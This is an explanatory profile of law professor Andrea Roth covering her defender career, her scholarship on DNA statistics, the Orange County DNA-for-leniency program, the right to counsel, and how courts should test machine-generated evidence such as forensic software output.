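# Andrea Roth: from public defender to evidence law scholar at UC Berkeley

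## Career from Yale Law School to Berkeley, and the rules of evidence she works on

Andrea Roth is a professor at UC Berkeley School of Law. She studies evidence law, the rules that govern what a jury may hear at trial and how each side may test the other's evidence. Most of her writing concerns criminal cases in which some of the proof comes from a laboratory or a computer, such as a DNA match or the output of forensic software. Before becoming an academic, she spent nine years as a public defender in Washington, D.C.

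In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would require a judge to find certain machine output reliable before a jury could see it. Roth, who had written about the same problem in her 2017 article "Machine Testimony", was one of fifteen witnesses scheduled for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing on Proposed Amendments* (2026). A bill by Representative Mark Takano addressed a related problem, the refusal of software owners to show defendants how a forensic program works because the code is a trade secret. The bill would have barred that argument in criminal cases and given defendants a working copy of the software. Berkeley Law's *Pushing Toward Forensic Fairness* (2020) links the bill to research by Roth and her colleague Rebecca Wexler, but credits a 2015 op-ed by Wexler alone as the original inspiration.

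### From New Mexico to the Public Defender Service

Roth earned a B.S. in mathematics and a B.A. in political science at the University of New Mexico, then a law degree at Yale. She also clerked for Justice Dana Fabe of the Alaska Supreme Court, according to *Andrea Roth*, her contributor biography at Inquest. Clerks, usually recent law graduates, research cases and help judges draft opinions.

Roth then spent nine years in Washington at the Public Defender Service (PDS), the publicly funded office that represents people in the city who face criminal charges and cannot pay for a lawyer. PDS also trains other defense lawyers and publishes material for the private attorneys who take appointed cases. She joined the Berkeley faculty in 2011 after three years at Stanford, so her time as a defender ran from about 1999 to 2008.

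Roth did both trial and appellate work. A trial defender investigates the charge, asks the judge to exclude evidence that the law does not allow, questions the prosecution's witnesses and argues to the jury. An appellate defender normally comes in after a conviction, works from a transcript instead of questioning witnesses, and tries to persuade a higher court that the trial judge made a legal mistake that mattered. Some appeals come before the trial. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals decided one of these in *US v. Jenkins* (2005), the case where Roth's role is easiest to see. She was lead counsel for the defendant.

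In June 1999 police found Dennis Dolinger stabbed to death in the basement of his house. An unknown person's blood was on many of the samples from the scene, so the killer had apparently been hurt too. Police arrested a man who had used Dolinger's credit card, but his DNA did not match. That November, Virginia officials compared the unknown profile with 101,905 offenders in their database and found one match, Raymond Jenkins. Lawyers call this a cold hit, a database match to someone nobody had suspected. The Virginia search compared eight locations on the DNA. The FBI then took fresh blood from Jenkins and found that his DNA matched at thirteen.

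Experts disagreed about what a jury should hear about such a match. The FBI's method was to look up how common each of the thirteen variations is and multiply the frequencies together. If three variations each turn up in one person in ten, and they are independent, one person in a thousand has all three. For Jenkins the result was about one in 26 quintillion among African Americans. But investigators had searched a database of a hundred thousand people to find him, and a chance match becomes more likely as more people are checked. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, had proposed two corrections for this. In 1992 it recommended discarding the locations used in the search and calculating from the others. In 1996 it recommended multiplying the FBI's figure by the size of the database. Two statisticians, David Balding and Peter Donnelly, thought instead that a search that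 finds one match makes that match slightly stronger evidence, because it also rules out everyone else in the database.

The choice of method mattered less in some versions than in others. Multiplying one in 26 quintillion by 101,905 still gives about one in 255 trillion. The 1992 method would have left only five locations to compare, and a chance match is far more likely at five locations than at thirteen.

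Washington's courts then used the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 case, which admits a new scientific technique only if the relevant scientists generally accept it. The defense argued that the experts' dispute over these methods proved there was no general acceptance. It did not try to show that any of them was right. The trial judge agreed and excluded the FBI's statistics and, with them, the match. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed in December 2005, ruling against Roth's side. It found that scientists agreed about the mathematics behind every formula and the results each produced, so *Frye* did not bar the evidence.

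She also worked on two appeals that grew out of a joint challenge to the FBI's DNA methods. Her name is on the briefs in *Roberts v. United States* (2007) and *Veney v. United States* (2007), both in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, although other PDS lawyers argued them. The *Veney* opinion shows the choices a defender faces when the evidence is scientific. The joint litigation over the two men's DNA evidence lasted about a year. The judge repeatedly asked the PDS lawyers why they had not had the samples retested, as a local statute allowed, and wrote that retesting was a simple check on false positives. This was a fair point, but a retest that confirms the first result leaves the defense worse off. Veney's lawyers later told the prosecution that they had hired a DNA expert, but they called no witnesses at trial.

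On appeal they argued, among other things, that the FBI's methods failed the *Frye* test and that the trial judge had admitted testimony based on FBI laboratory reports and notes without giving Veney the chance to confront the people who wrote them. The court affirmed the convictions.

In an interview with the Berkeley Technology Law Journal recorded in April 2025, Roth said she concentrates on machine-generated proof of guilt at trial because it has interested her and because other scholars had somewhat neglected it. She added that others had already written a great deal about algorithms that predict whether a defendant will offend again.

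### Stanford and Berkeley

At Stanford she held a Thomas Grey Fellowship, a temporary post for lawyers moving into academic work. Her article on whether a DNA match alone can support a conviction dates from this period. Berkeley hired her in 2011, and she was still an assistant professor when she published *Defying DNA* (Roth, 2013), an article on juries that convict despite DNA results pointing to innocence. In her author's note, she thanked David Sklansky and Edward Imwinkelried, two senior evidence scholars who also became her co-authors.

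She and Sklansky write a casebook on evidence, a textbook that teaches American law students through edited court opinions. She, Imwinkelried, Jane Moriarty and Valena Beety write a treatise on scientific evidence, a reference work that lawyers and judges consult when they argue or decide whether a court should accept a technique. The American Law Institute's *Professor Andrea L. Roth* lists her fields as criminal law, criminal procedure and evidence.

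Roth received the law school's Rutter Award for Teaching Excellence in 2016, and in 2019 she was one of four recipients of Berkeley's campus-wide Distinguished Teaching Award. Women of Berkeley Law and the Berkeley Criminal Law Journal have also given her teaching awards. In 2017 she won the Prytanean Faculty Award, which goes each year to one untenured woman on the faculty.

A 2015 Hellman Fellowship paid for Roth's training in qualitative methods, according to Hellman Fellows' *Andrea Roth*. She used those methods to study a database in Orange County, California, where prosecutors had collected DNA from more than 180,000 people charged with petty misdemeanors in return for a dismissal or a lighter plea offer. She sat in on court sessions, went through records and interviewed defendants, judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers. The study was a departure from most of her other work, which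 relies on cases and rules, and the resulting article was the last item in her tenure file.

In the April 2025 interview, the Berkeley Technology Law Journal introduced her as the Barry Tarlow Chancellor's Chair in Criminal Justice and a co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. She was still at Berkeley when the rules committee met in January 2026. She is also a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts influential restatements of the law. Berkeley Law's *Faculty Awards & Honors* reported her election in 2022.

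Roth's current position at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, is unclear. NIST runs a network of committees that develop standards for forensic laboratories, and legal specialists advise the scientists on how courts will use their results. Several biographies still describe Roth as a member of its "Legal Resource Committee", a name from before NIST reorganized the network and moved the members of such committees into task groups. Berkeley Law reported in 2022 that she had been appointed to chair the Legal Task Group. NIST's *Legal Resource Task Group OSAC Affiliates* (2023) lists her as an affiliate, but the agenda of its *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2025) lists L. Garcia as reporting for the legal group. Roth has probably given up the chair, and she may or may not still be a member.

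### The rules of evidence in one imagined trial

Roth told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the existing rules on witness credibility "are really built for human witnesses".

Suppose federal prosecutors try a man for robbing a post office. Their witnesses are a neighbor, who saw someone run out of the back door at dusk and later picked the defendant out of a set of photographs, and a laboratory analyst, who swabbed the door handle and found a mixture of several people's DNA. They also have a printout from probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how strongly a mixed sample supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. The figure on the printout is 40,000, which means the DNA on the handle is 40,000 times more likely if the defendant is one of the contributors than if he is not.

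The prosecutor must first authenticate the printout by offering enough evidence that it is what she claims it is. The analyst can do this in a minute or two by testifying that she ran this program on that swab and it produced this page. This low threshold protects the jury against a forged or mislabeled page, and judges now worry a good deal about forgery because of fake video. The federal rule does let a party authenticate a result by describing the process behind it and showing that the process is accurate, but a judge can accept that showing without looking closely at how the program got to 40,000. A low threshold is usually enough for a gun or a glove, which contains no claim that could be mistaken, but witnesses do make claims, and the law has other tools for testing them.

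The best known of these is the rule against hearsay. Say the neighbor stays at home, and a police officer tells the jury what she told him. Her words are hearsay, which is a person's statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Roth explained in the interview that the rule is meant to make people give their accounts in court, where they take an oath, face the other side and answer its questions. Witnesses who can go to prison for lying under oath have a reason to be careful, and jurors can watch them as they answer.

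The hearsay rule does not cover the printout, even though the program produced its figure in a laboratory and the prosecutor wants the jury to believe it. The rule applies to statements by a "declarant", and a declarant is a person. Cristina Cambo, another witness on the January 2026 schedule, asked in her outline whether the committee should widen that definition to include AI. Roth thinks the courts are right to leave machines outside the hearsay rule, since nobody would learn anything from putting a computer under oath, but she does not conclude that the figure needs no testing.

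Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the opposing side. To test the neighbor's eyesight, memory and honesty, the defense lawyer can ask how far away she was, whether she had her glasses on and whether the officer hinted at which photograph to choose. The lawyer can also ask the analyst whether she might have switched two tubes, or whether she knew the suspect's name before she began. But if he asks her why the answer was 40,000 and not 400, she may only be able to reply that this is what the program gave her.

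Live testimony is still not a reliable way to detect lies. In the same interview, Roth pointed out that jurors can misread a witness who avoids eye contact or speaks an unfamiliar form of English, and may mistake cultural or racial differences for dishonesty. She would keep live trials anyway, partly for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. She thinks defendants have an interest in being accused face to face, and that jurors who judge them morally should have to be in the same room.

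In a criminal case, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause also gives the defendant, but not the prosecutor, the right to face the witnesses against him. Because this right is constitutional, an ordinary exception to the hearsay rule does not automatically override it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that a laboratory certificate prepared for use at trial counts as the statement of a witness, so if the prosecutor submits the analyst's signed report in place of the analyst, the defense can object and insist that the analyst appear. The defendant has no comparable way to confront the program, though its figure may be more damaging than the analyst's statement.

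Impeachment means attacking the credibility of a source. Suppose a neighbor told police that the robber had a beard, but at trial she describes a clean-shaven man. The defense lawyer can read her earlier words to the jury. He knows about them because federal courts and most states require the side that calls a witness to hand over that witness's previous statements on the subject. If the neighbor doesn't testify but her hearsay statement is admitted, Federal Rule 806 still lets a lawyer impeach her.

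Suppose the analyst had also run the software a week earlier, assuming that three people had touched the handle instead of four, and it had returned 900. A lawyer would badly want to know that, and one who knew could ask the analyst about it. But Rule 806 applies to declarants, and the duty to hand over a witness's earlier statements was not written for a program's earlier results.

The last safeguard is Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. Before the analyst gives an opinion, the judge must find that she is qualified, that she has enough facts, that her methods are reliable and that she has applied them reliably to this case. Lawyers often call this *Daubert* scrutiny, after a 1993 Supreme Court decision. It is the only safeguard in the list aimed directly at method, and it could catch a bad program if the analyst relies on the software for her opinion, because the judge can then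 ask whether the software works. But Rule 702 applies to a witness who testifies as an expert. If the prosecutor can authenticate the printout through an office clerk and never calls the analyst, the jury may see the figure of 40,000 even though no one has had to show that the program is reliable.

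## Writing on DNA evidence and the automation of criminal justice

### Convicting on a DNA match alone

The lawyers in *Jenkins* fought over which statistic a jury could hear, and did not have to settle whether a statistic alone could be enough to convict. In some cold-hit cases, the prosecution's only evidence is a database match to DNA from the scene, with no eyewitness, confession or known link between the defendant and the victim. In *Safety in Numbers*, Roth (2010) concluded that a jury may sometimes convict on that evidence alone.

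Roth argues that a bare DNA match is unusual evidence because its strength is almost entirely a matter of numbers, whereas nobody can express the worth of a confession as a percentage. Courts nevertheless had no rule for how strong the match must be, and they routinely misunderstood the statistics. Lawyers have traditionally explained proof beyond reasonable doubt as requiring jurors to actually believe that the defendant is guilty and to be morally certain of it, which means about as sure as people can be about human affairs. Neither requirement demands a method that never fails, so Roth concludes that an astronomically high probability that the defendant left the DNA can support a conviction, even though such convictions will occasionally be wrong.

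Because the evidence is just a number, Roth thought courts should also specify which number is enough. Otherwise one judge might send a case to the jury at a 95% probability that the defendant was the source of the DNA, while another threw one out at 99%. She proposed a minimum of 99.9% as a starting point, citing studies of jurors and the need for uniform verdicts that the public can accept. The judge would have to acquit if the probability fell below that threshold, but otherwise the jury would still decide.

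Laboratories report the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same DNA profile. This can be very different from the probability that a person who matches is the source. Suppose blood from a crime scene has a random match probability of one in 1 million, and 1 million people besides the real source could have left it. On average, one of those people will match by chance, and the real source will match too, so about two people will match. If the police have found one of them and know nothing else about him, the probability that he is the source is only about 50%.

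In general the probability is 1/(1 + Np), where N is the number of other possible sources and p is the random match probability. If the police can show that only 1,000 other people could have been at the scene, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.001, and the probability rises to 1/1.001, or about 99.9%. The case now just reaches Roth's threshold, even though the laboratory result has not changed. With a million other possible sources, the random match probability would have to be about one in a billion to reach the threshold. The formula assumes that everyone in the pool was equally likely to be the source before the test, that none of them is a close relative of the source, and that the laboratory made no mistake.

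A footnote to *Spit and Acquit* (Roth, 2019) gives the example of a California case in which a degraded sample had a random match probability of one in 1.1 million. Searching a database of 2 million men for that profile should produce about two matches by chance.

People who hear "one in a million" tend to think it is the chance that the defendant is innocent. Statisticians call this the prosecutor's fallacy, and Nautilus explains why it is wrong using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Experts make this mistake too. According to a National Academies teaching module, a leading DNA analyst made it in *McDaniel v. Brown* and also underestimated the chance that one of the defendant's brothers would match.

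Even with a fixed threshold, the two sides would still have a major disagreement over who belongs in the pool of possible suspects. A prosecutor will want to count only men of the right age who lived nearby, while the defense will want to count everyone who could have driven there. No laboratory can measure this, so the 99.9% figure would rest partly on an ordinary, disputable judgment about the facts.

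Many philosophers and lawyers object to convicting anyone on statistics alone, however strong. In a standard example, a stadium sold ten tickets but has eighty people inside. A spectator picked at random is 87.5% likely to have sneaked in, yet few people would convict that person, because the same evidence counts against the ten who paid. Raising the probability to 999 in 1,000 does not obviously help, because the evidence is still not specific to that person, and anyone who convicts on such evidence accepts in advance that some innocent people will be punished.

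A DNA match is better evidence than mere membership in a group, because it starts from a trace that one person left behind. But if the pool is large and the profile is common, the match also only places the defendant in a small group, so it is better evidence only when the profile is extremely rare relative to the size of the pool. Convicting on a DNA match can punish innocent people, but so can relying on eyewitnesses and confessions, and nobody knows how often they do.

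It is harder to infer the defendant's guilt from the source of the DNA. Roth cites at least sixteen documented cases in which a cold hit led to a false accusation because a laboratory had contaminated, mislabeled or misread a sample. She also describes a man whose DNA was found at the scene of a murder he had nothing to do with, apparently because an emergency worker had treated him for intoxication before going there. In *State v. Dawson* (2021), which Temple Law School discusses, investigators took DNA samples from a group of men and excluded all but Dawson as the source of the DNA on a gun. About one in 1.5 million African Americans would have fit the profile. The Connecticut Supreme Court still found that this was not enough to convict him.

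### The Orange County database

A cold hit requires a DNA database. In a 2019 article based on fieldwork in Orange County, Roth describes how some 150,000 people came to be in one. California requires DNA from people convicted of or arrested for felonies, though arrestees can have their profiles removed if the case fails. It does not require DNA from people accused of petty misdemeanors. In April 2007 the Orange County District Attorney began offering them leniency in exchange for it. Local lawyers named the arrangement "spit and acquit", although the office takes a cheek swab and nobody is acquitted.

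Roth watched the process at the county's largest courthouse. A prosecutor calls out some names, takes the group into the hallway and explains the deal to each person. Giving a sample costs $75. Those who accept sign a one-page form that lets the office keep their DNA permanently and search it against other DNA. They also give up the right to challenge how the office obtained or used it. Then they walk down the hall to a window, where an assistant photographs them and takes the swab. Most have no lawyer. The prosecutors she observed told people they could ask for one, but none of the defendants she saw did so. When one person asked the judge what rights the form gave away, the judge said these were legal questions that a judge could not answer.

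Roth spent two days in court in February 2016 and drew on twenty-six interviews, two of them conducted by colleagues at UC Irvine. Ten were with defense lawyers, four with prosecutors and only four with defendants, so the article explains how the deal works much better than how defendants feel about it. The office told her that it held 149,812 defendants' profiles in January 2017, but refused to release the defendants' ethnic makeup or say what had happened to the matches. The Intercept (2021) reported nearly 200,000 profiles as of 2019.

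Her criticism starts with public safety. Prosecutors offer dismissals to people who seem harmless, who are the least useful people to track if the aim is to solve rapes and murders. The office reported 776 matches in ten years. When Roth asked how many had led to a prosecution, it pointed her to five cases, and she found that the database had helped in three. One was a cinema robbery that police solved through DNA on a pair of latex gloves. In another, the state database should already have held the man's profile, but someone had failed to upload it. Of the two cases where the database hadn't helped, one was a murder involving a man whose DNA had never been in the Orange County database. Roth says that solving three serious crimes is still a real benefit. Some of the other 771 matches may also have mattered, but outsiders can't tell without the office's records.

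She also doubts that the defendants really consented. One woman saw no risk in giving a sample because "I'm not a murderer", and the form included nothing about contamination or stray DNA. Others misjudged what they were getting in return. A drunk driver in California often faces two charges that merge at sentencing, so a prosecutor who drops one of them in exchange for DNA gives up almost nothing. Most people in the hallway would not know this, though a lawyer would.

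A related worry is what criminologists call net widening, in which a lenient alternative draws in people the system would otherwise have let go. One judge told Roth that judges had begun to suspect prosecutors of filing weak cases just to get the DNA. In the program's first year, misdemeanor pleas and trials at the main courthouse rose from 5,510 to 8,494. But the office changed other policies around the same time, and Roth does not treat the figures as proof. She is more confident about plea deals, because the office had made DNA a standard condition of nearly all of them.

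The prosecutors collected DNA because they believed that most crime is local and that people who commit serious crimes often begin with small ones. They stressed that defendants agree to the exchange and get something valuable for it. One man whose public intoxication charge had just been dropped told Roth that he preferred this to a conviction or another day in court. The office said that it audited the database every year and that only its two forensic scientists could see the profiles. Its researcher found that people in the database reoffended less than other defendants, but she acknowledged that those willing to give DNA might have been less likely to reoffend anyway, and that many of them had taken life skills classes or done community service as part of the deal.

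Two UC Irvine professors, William Thompson and Simon Cole, sued to stop the program. Cole had collaborated on Roth's research. Roth, Garrett and Garcia Missri (2022) filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting them in *Thompson v. Spitzer*. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Thompson v. Spitzer* summarizes their case that the program is opaque, does little for public safety and gives prosecutors unchecked power. In 2023 the state Court of Appeal revived the suit, holding that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" that the program was unconstitutional as the office ran it, according to Law360's *Calif. Court OKs Challenge To 'Spit And Acquit' DNA Collection*. The ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, and the District Attorney's spokesperson told Courthouse News that the court had not addressed the merits. The District Attorney by then was Todd Spitzer, who had argued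 in 2015, as a county supervisor and a political enemy of the previous District Attorney, that the office should not be in charge of DNA analysis.

### Who decides what to automate

The Orange County office also bought rapid DNA machines, at about $250,000 each, so it could test crime scene samples without waiting for the county laboratory. A public defender's office can rarely afford them. In *Trial by Machine*, Roth (2016) had already argued that criminal justice is automated unevenly, in a pattern that tends to follow the state's interests.

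Roth compares DNA software with fingerprint work. Prosecutors praise the software as objective, and it usually makes the statistics look worse for the defendant. They are less eager to automate the judgment of fingerprint examiners, whose confident claims of identity a program might weaken. The state is also inconsistent about the polygraph, or lie detector. Prosecutors attack it as unreliable at trial, where the defendant is usually the one offering the result, but the state routinely uses polygraph results in hearings on whether to revoke someone's probation.

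This is partly defensible because a probation hearing has a lower standard of proof than a trial, so a judge can reasonably consider weaker evidence. But a lower standard should admit weak evidence from both sides, and it does not explain why courts would use a machine's results to help jail someone if they consider the machine too unreliable to help clear him.

Roth proposes "trial by cyborg", in which the whole process is designed around people and machines working together. She would guard against the errors that automation brings and also look for places where machines are conspicuously absent, partly through what she calls "equitable surveillance". Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, praised the article for its historical range, from the polygraph to Breathalyzers and DNA. Roth again called for a human in the loop in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital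 and Machine Evidence* (2024), partly to protect equity and mercy.

Having a person oversee a machine does little good if that person just agrees with it, a problem Roth calls automation complacency. In her 2025 interview with the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, she said that the problem arises only where a human is supposed to exercise judgment, not in a process that everyone has chosen to automate fully. She does not consider judges complacent for consulting a risk score before deciding whether to jail someone until trial, unless they stop making the decision themselves. Her other examples were lawyers who file citations that ChatGPT has invented and police who let a facial recognition result influence how they then question an eyewitness.

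She also cited Brandon Mayfield, whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. By her account, a computer search returned the ten closest prints in the FBI's database, and Mayfield's was the best match. Everyone seemed to forget that the real bomber might not be in the database. This is close to the mistake in the cold-hit example, since a search of a very large collection will nearly always find something similar, and even the best match may be the wrong person.

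One remedy she suggested is sequential unmasking, in which an examiner does an independent analysis before learning results that might sway it. A fingerprint examiner would record the details of the print from the scene before seeing any candidate. This makes it harder to read a suspect's details into that print. It would not have put the real bomber on the list, though, and an examiner could still mistake a stranger's very similar print for a match. Roth would also bring in human factors engineers, who already work on keeping pilots and drivers alert when a machine does most of the flying or driving.

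Roth thinks some decisions should never go to machines. Machines, she said, "can tell us whether the light was red", but they cannot say whether someone drove recklessly, and they never will. Her claim about ability is a risky prediction, because a program can already read a case file and give a reasoned opinion on recklessness. Her claim about who has the right to condemn a person is stronger, and a better program would not affect it. Her wish to have jurors sit in the same room as the person they judge belongs with this second claim. The claim is also compatible with her view of cold hits, because a jury must still decide whether to call someone a murderer after a percentage has helped establish whose blood was on the floor.

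### A lawyer in every criminal case

Most of the people in the Orange County hallway had no lawyer, and under current law many of them had no right to one. The Supreme Court held in *Scott v. Illinois* (1979) that a state need not provide a lawyer for a poor defendant who is not sentenced to jail. In *The Embarrassing Sixth Amendment*, Roth (2024) argues that this rule contradicts the Constitution's guarantee of "the assistance of counsel" in "all criminal prosecutions".

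Her argument depends mostly on the text of the Sixth Amendment and doesn't involve forensic science. The word "all" makes no exception for minor crimes, and when the framers wanted to limit a right to certain crimes, they said so. Dictionaries, commentaries and cases from the period do not appear to restrict "criminal prosecutions" to serious charges. English law allowed lawyers more freely in misdemeanor cases than in felony cases. Congress seems to have known this in 1964, when it left petty offenses out of a law paying for federal defense lawyers. Its committee wrote that the amendment applied to petty offenses "without doubt" but that the money was needed more elsewhere.

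*Scott* relied largely on the cost to the states. Roth thinks the present Court would find the decision awkward to defend, because a majority of the justices say they follow the text and that a right in the Bill of Rights means the same thing in state court as in federal court. So she asks why progressives, who would like more defendants to have lawyers, have not made this argument. Her title adapts that of a 1989 essay by Sanford Levinson, who suggested that liberal scholars avoided the Second Amendment for fear that its text supported gun owners.

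She suspects they have a similar fear about *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 decision that gave poor defendants in state courts a right to a free lawyer. A court that read the text strictly might find only a right to hire one. The risk is serious because Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have already questioned whether *Gideon* fits the original meaning, and poor people charged with felonies have far more to lose than a petty offender has to gain. Roth answers that keeping quiet will not stop the Court from taking up the issue, and that *Gideon*'s supporters have good textual arguments, which they should have ready.

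Others worry that the Court would save money by approving a weaker version of the right for state courts, and that it might then weaken other rights in the same way. Roth considers this unlikely after *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), in which the Court firmly rejected such two-tier rights. Some reformers believe that defense lawyers mainly lend respectability to an unjust system. Roth, a former public defender, accepts that they may have that effect, but says that lawyers unquestionably get better results for individual defendants. She notes that some places now provide the lawyer automatically, so that defendants cannot waive the right while negotiating a plea deal in the hallway.

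## Why a machine's statement is not hearsay and still needs testing

In 2003 officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States after being deported. He said he had been on the Mexican side, waiting for instructions from a smuggler. The officers testified that they knew the area and believed they were north of the border. One of them had also taken the coordinates from a GPS device and entered them into Google Earth, which marked the spot with a digital tack on the American side. Roth begins *Machine Testimony* (2017) with this case because the defendant argued that the tack was hearsay.

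The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in 2015. It accepted that the tack was an assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand, but a program had placed it. The court thought that authentication or judicial notice could deal with any doubts about accuracy. Judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it.

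Roth thinks the court was right about hearsay but wrong about authentication. Authentication would establish that the image came from Google Earth, but the defendant disputed whether the tack was in the right place. The officer could answer questions about typing in the numbers but could not say much about how the software turned them into a point on a map.

The hearsay rule works by bringing the speaker into court, but a program's output is the same there as anywhere else, so Roth concludes that this is the wrong rule for machines. Still, the tack, like the officer's own testimony, is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and the jury needs some way to judge that process. Roth calls such output "machine conveyance" rather than "assertion" because, in hearsay law, "assertion" implies an intention to assert something.

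### Which machines count as sources

Roth's test depends on what a party wants the evidence to prove. If the jury must believe what a machine reports, and the machine could be wrong, then the machine is a source and its credibility matters. Even a simple thermometer is a source when a party offers its reading to show that a room was cold. But if a party offers a program's printout only to show that the printer had ink, the program's credibility doesn't matter, however opaque the program is.

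She excludes machines that only carry a person's words, such as an email system, or help a person observe or test something, such as a microscope. Photographs, breath tests, computer-generated business records and DNA software all count when a party relies on what they report. Some machines are hard to place. A tape recorder repeats a voice, but automatic transcription has to interpret it and may misinterpret a strong accent.

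Roth argues that courts can speak of a machine's credibility even though it cannot intend to lie, because a legal category only has to help them reach accurate verdicts, whether or not machines have minds. For a thermometer, the word "reliability" would work just as well. The comparison with witnesses is more useful for complicated software, because it suggests specific things to request, such as the program's earlier answers, that nobody would think to request for physical evidence like a glove or a knife.

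### How a machine can mislead

Lawyers traditionally worry that a human source may be insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken about what they saw. Roth lists three equivalent "black box dangers" for machines: falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error.

Falsehood by design can be deliberate, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. It can also arise without anyone planning it. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to the food.

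A machine is inarticulate when its result is sound but people are likely to misread it. Roth imagines an eyewitness who says "damn sure" to mean about 80% sure, while the jury takes it to mean 99%. A diagnostic program that reports the "most likely" cause of death creates the same problem. So does a working thermometer placed in front of an air duct, or one with a battery so weak that an eight on its display looks like a six.

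Analytical error covers coding mistakes, poor assumptions and bad inputs. A breath-test machine estimates blood alcohol from breath alcohol, using a ratio that some defense experts say varies from person to person. The machine may also count alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from the lungs if the operator tests a suspect too soon after the suspect vomits. Programs that learn from examples can pick up a pattern that exists only in those examples.

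### Why questioning the programmer is not enough

Some defendants have argued that the programmer is the real speaker, so a machine's output is the programmer's hearsay. If courts agreed, the prosecution would have to call the programmer or lose the evidence. Roth rejects the argument because the programmer didn't observe what the machine reports. The person who wrote the code for a blood-testing machine, for example, doesn't know whether a particular defendant's blood contained drugs. Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral supervisor, who influenced the expert's opinion but doesn't have to defend it in court.

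Other courts have accepted the programmer's testimony as a substitute for testing the machine. In her interview with the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Roth attributed this view to New York's highest court and called it obviously inadequate. A programmer can explain in general terms how the software works, but may not know what it has reported before, exactly what the validation studies covered, or how it would respond to different facts. If the system learns from data, the programmer may not even know why it gave a particular answer. Engineers require stress tests for software that runs banks and elevators, and would never accept two hours of the programmer's testimony instead.

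Roth thinks the programmer's testimony can help test a machine's statement, but it should not be the only test. *Machine Testimony* allows for requiring that testimony where a jury needs it, and for calling the people who entered the data.

### What she would use instead

Most of Roth's proposals would give the jury more information. She does not want a general ban on evidence from risky machines, which would be hard to draft and would exclude a lot of good evidence, since even a complex and secret program like Google Earth is usually accurate.

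Some of the safeguards Roth proposes would apply before any trial. An expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine used in New Jersey, reported 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The courts still admitted the machine's results, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false reading, but the state's supreme court ordered changes to the program. Roth would require software used in litigation to meet the industry's own standards for design and testing. She would also have a public committee, rather than the manufacturer, decide questions such as how uncertain a DNA result must be before the program calls it inconclusive.

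Before trial, the other side should be able to run the program with different assumptions, see its earlier results on the same sample, and read the source code if necessary. The judge should apply a reliability test to the machine itself, and should consult software engineers as well as DNA scientists when deciding whether experts accept it. At trial, lawyers should be able to impeach the machine with its inconsistent results. Judges could warn jurors about known weaknesses or require other evidence before a conviction.

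She doesn't trust validation studies to do all of this. They often use good samples, while the software is most useful for bad ones. They can also show how often a program wrongly includes a stranger in a DNA mixture without showing whether its statistic, a likelihood ratio like the 40,000 in the post office case, is right. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* quotes two statisticians who point out that a likelihood ratio, unlike the concentration of a chemical, has no true value to check it against.

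Researchers can partly check a program's figures, though, by running it on enough strangers' profiles. If the figures are right, no more than about one non-contributor in 300,000 should get a ratio of 300,000 or higher. They can't test a ratio of ten trillion this way, because there aren't enough people on Earth.

### Two programs and one DNA sample

*People v. Hillary* is Roth's main example of why these safeguards matter. In 2011 someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, a former college soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother. According to Roth, they found no match between Hillary's DNA and dozens of samples from the scene and the boy's body and clothing. Analysts could not tell whether Hillary had contributed to a DNA mixture under one of the boy's fingernails.

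In 2013 police sent the data to Mark Perlin, the creator of TrueAllele, who reported the next year that the program had found "no statistical support for a match". A new district attorney, who had promised to find the killer, then had the data analyzed with a rival program, STRmix, which produced a figure of 300,000 in favor of Hillary being a contributor. In her article, Roth describes him as 300,000 times more likely than a random person to have contributed, which is correct only if the two were equally likely to have contributed before the test.

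In the interview, Roth called the two conclusions "diametrically opposed", which slightly overstates the difference, because finding no support for a match is not the same as ruling someone out. The difference was still large enough that it could decide a case. One company blamed the other's program, while the second blamed the settings and assumptions people had entered.

The judge excluded the STRmix result in an order dated August 26, 2016. He found that scientists generally accepted the program, but the state laboratory that had produced the raw data had not done its own validation studies, which New York required. Hillary was acquitted at trial in September. The existing *Frye* test, which requires that scientists accept a method, did lead to the result's exclusion, but because of missing validation studies that another laboratory could have completed with some paperwork and a few months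 of testing.

Roth's safeguards would have revealed more about the disagreement. With access to both programs, the defense could have tested the claim that the settings were responsible by changing one at a time and checking whether the figure of 300,000 changed. Disclosure of earlier outputs would have shown whether STRmix had given other answers for the same fingernail. Prosecutors must already hand over important evidence that favors the defendant, which probably includes TrueAllele's report, but they can easily regard a slightly lower STRmix figure as unimportant.

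Validating each program on small, mixed samples like this one would have shown how often it went wrong. Reading the source code might have revealed a bug. STRmix's developers had already disclosed some coding errors, which they said could only make a match look weaker. But two bug-free programs can still disagree if their developers made different assumptions, so reading the code might not have settled the disagreement.

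Questioning the programmer did reveal a human decision about how much doubt to tolerate. At a hearing in July 2016, STRmix's creator, John Buckleton, explained that he had chosen to treat any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. The defense could challenge that choice, but his explanation wouldn't have shown how the program behaved with other settings.

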